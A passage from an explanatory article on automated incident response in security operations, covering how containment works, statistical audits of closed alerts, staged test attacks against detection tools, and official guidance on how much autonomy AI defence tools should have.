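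To contain a laptop, the software makes other machines running Microsoft's protection refuse connections to and from it. The intruder keeps control of the laptop but can't easily use it to reach those machines. The software can also disable a compromised account. Analysts see these actions alongside the incident and can reverse them, and administrators can exempt particular accounts. A company might exempt the account that runs its payroll because *C* is so high, but an intruder who knows about the exemption would then know which account to steal.

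The design follows most of the cost rule. It requires several pieces of evidence, uses reversible actions, and brings in people immediately afterwards. But a customer can't work out *p* from the phrase "high confidence". They would need to know how many machines and accounts were contained and how many of those turned out to be harmless, preferably split by type of machine.

ReliaQuest's four-minute average has the same problem. A tool that contains machines in four minutes could still be wrong most of the time, or be right but miss most attacks. A buyer could reasonably ask any vendor for the number of wrongful containments, attacks contained, and attacks detected but not contained over the same period.

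### Checking the alerts nobody read

A team can look for missed attacks by having analysts check a random sample of closed alerts.

If *n* random checks of closed alerts find no attacks, the 95% upper bound on the fraction that are attacks is about 3/*n*. This is the highest fraction still reasonably consistent with a clean result. If the fraction is *m*, the chance of finding no attacks is (1 − *m*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% gives *m* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With 300 clean checks, the bound is 1%, so 50,000 closed alerts could still include 500 attacks.

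| Random checks, no misses found | Upper bound on the miss rate | Possible attacks among 50,000 closed alerts | Analyst hours at 12 checks an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 1,500 | 8 |
| 300 | 1% | 500 | 25 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 150 | 83 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 50 | 250 |

The miss rate here is the share of the software's closed alerts that were about real attacks, not the share of real attacks it missed. If the software escalated 200 alerts about real attacks and closed another 500 such alerts, it caught only 29% of them.

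The bound also assumes that the auditor recognises every attack in the sample. If the auditor recognises only a share *s* of attacks, the bound becomes 3/(*n* × *s*). Analysts in the phishing trial caught 54% of wrongly cleared emails when they could see the agent's verdict and 83% when they couldn't. At those rates, the bound after 300 clean checks would be about 930 missed attacks with the verdict visible and about 600 with it hidden. Hiding the verdict adds no work and improves the audit as much as adding 160 checks.

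Audits can also come too late. If a sample of last quarter's alerts contains no errors, that doesn't show how the tool will handle a technique that attackers started using this week. Checking three or four alerts a day throughout the quarter gives reviewers some chance of catching a change in time to respond.

#### Looking where misses are likely

Analysts will find more missed attacks if they check riskier alerts more often. Suppose 2,000 of the 50,000 closed alerts concern unfamiliar activity or important machines, and this group contains 30 of the 40 attacks the software missed. A random sample of 300 from all closed alerts has a 21% chance of including at least one missed attack. Checking 200 alerts from the risky group and 100 from the rest raises the chance to about 96%.

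If only two of the 40 missed attacks are in the risky group and the rest look ordinary, the same plan still has about a 25% chance of finding one. So the team loses little by concentrating its effort, even when it has guessed wrong about where the attacks are.

Risk-weighted sampling makes the estimated total of missed attacks somewhat less certain. The team calculates that total by multiplying the number of attacks found in each group by the group's size divided by the number of alerts checked in it, then adding the results. Three attacks among the 200 risky alerts checked would suggest 30 in that group. Finding none among 100 ordinary alerts suggests zero, but the upper bound is 3% of the ordinary group, or 1,440 attacks. A team that wants both early warnings and a useful bound needs a sizeable random sample alongside the risk-weighted one.

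#### Planting attacks

A team can also stage its own attacks and count how many the software closes. If it stages 30 and the software escalates all of them, the upper bound on the share of attacks missed is about 10%. Reaching the same conclusion by sampling closed alerts could take thousands of checks. Small tests still leave a lot of uncertainty, though. GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes in 12 runs on Zero Energy are consistent with a failure rate of up to 22%.

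The result applies only to attacks like the ones the team planted, so thirty familiar port scans would show only how the tool handles port scans. A test of novel attacks needs techniques that the model's developers did not train on or tune against, and these must be kept secret until the test is over.

AI models could make varied test attacks much cheaper. At the median cost in the Zero Energy test, 30 attempts would come to about $5,000, which many companies could afford. Kutscher reports that Mandiant's testers already use AI-driven techniques when they attack clients' networks with permission. OpenAI restricts the most capable hacking functions to approved users. A sensible team would run a model on a copy of its network before trying the real one.

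### Autonomy levels and official guidance

Proposals for governing automation mostly sort tasks by how much freedom the software should have. Mohsin and colleagues tie their five levels of autonomy to the complexity of the task, the importance of the system and the trust the software has earned. People stay closely involved at the lower levels and mainly supervise at the higher ones.

The cost rule supports the general idea, since a high *C* calls for a high threshold, but it also suggests that setting one level for each task is too coarse. Both of the following actions are incident response, but isolating a laptop at night may need only a 1% chance of attack, while isolating a production server at noon may need more than 80%. A written policy would be more useful if it listed specific actions on specific kinds of machine, with separate rules for the hours when no analyst is available.

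The evidence for the levels comes from a simulated network in which Mohsin and colleagues tested an assistant built on ChatGPT. They report better efficiency and less work for analysts. A simulation can show that the arrangement can work, but not that its trust thresholds suit a live SOC facing attacks the assistant has never seen.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* introduces joint work with the National Cyber Security Centre, which encourages defenders to use AI to strengthen systems, find and investigate threats, and automate the response. In December 2025, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a preliminary draft of its Cyber AI Profile. It applies NIST's general cybersecurity framework to protecting AI systems, using AI for defence and resisting attacks that use AI. The draft describes outcomes for organisations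 to aim for but leaves them to choose their own thresholds.

Guidance for industrial systems is more cautious. In December 2025, security agencies from the United States, Australia and several other countries published principles for using AI in operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps and turbines. The agencies advise operators to keep people involved in important decisions and to make sure equipment fails safely when the AI is wrong. In these systems, a wrongful block might injure someone or cut off a town's water, so *C* can be high enough to rule out automatic action at almost any *p*.

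Some parts of this advice are better supported than others. Incident data show that some attacks move too fast for human review, although most of the data come from companies that sell faster response. The institute's test supports the warning about autonomous attackers, but nobody was defending the test network. The recommendation to keep a person involved rests mainly on the harm that mistakes can cause in places like a water plant. There is much less evidence that a person improves accuracy, because people in the phishing trial who could see a wrong verdict often agreed with it.
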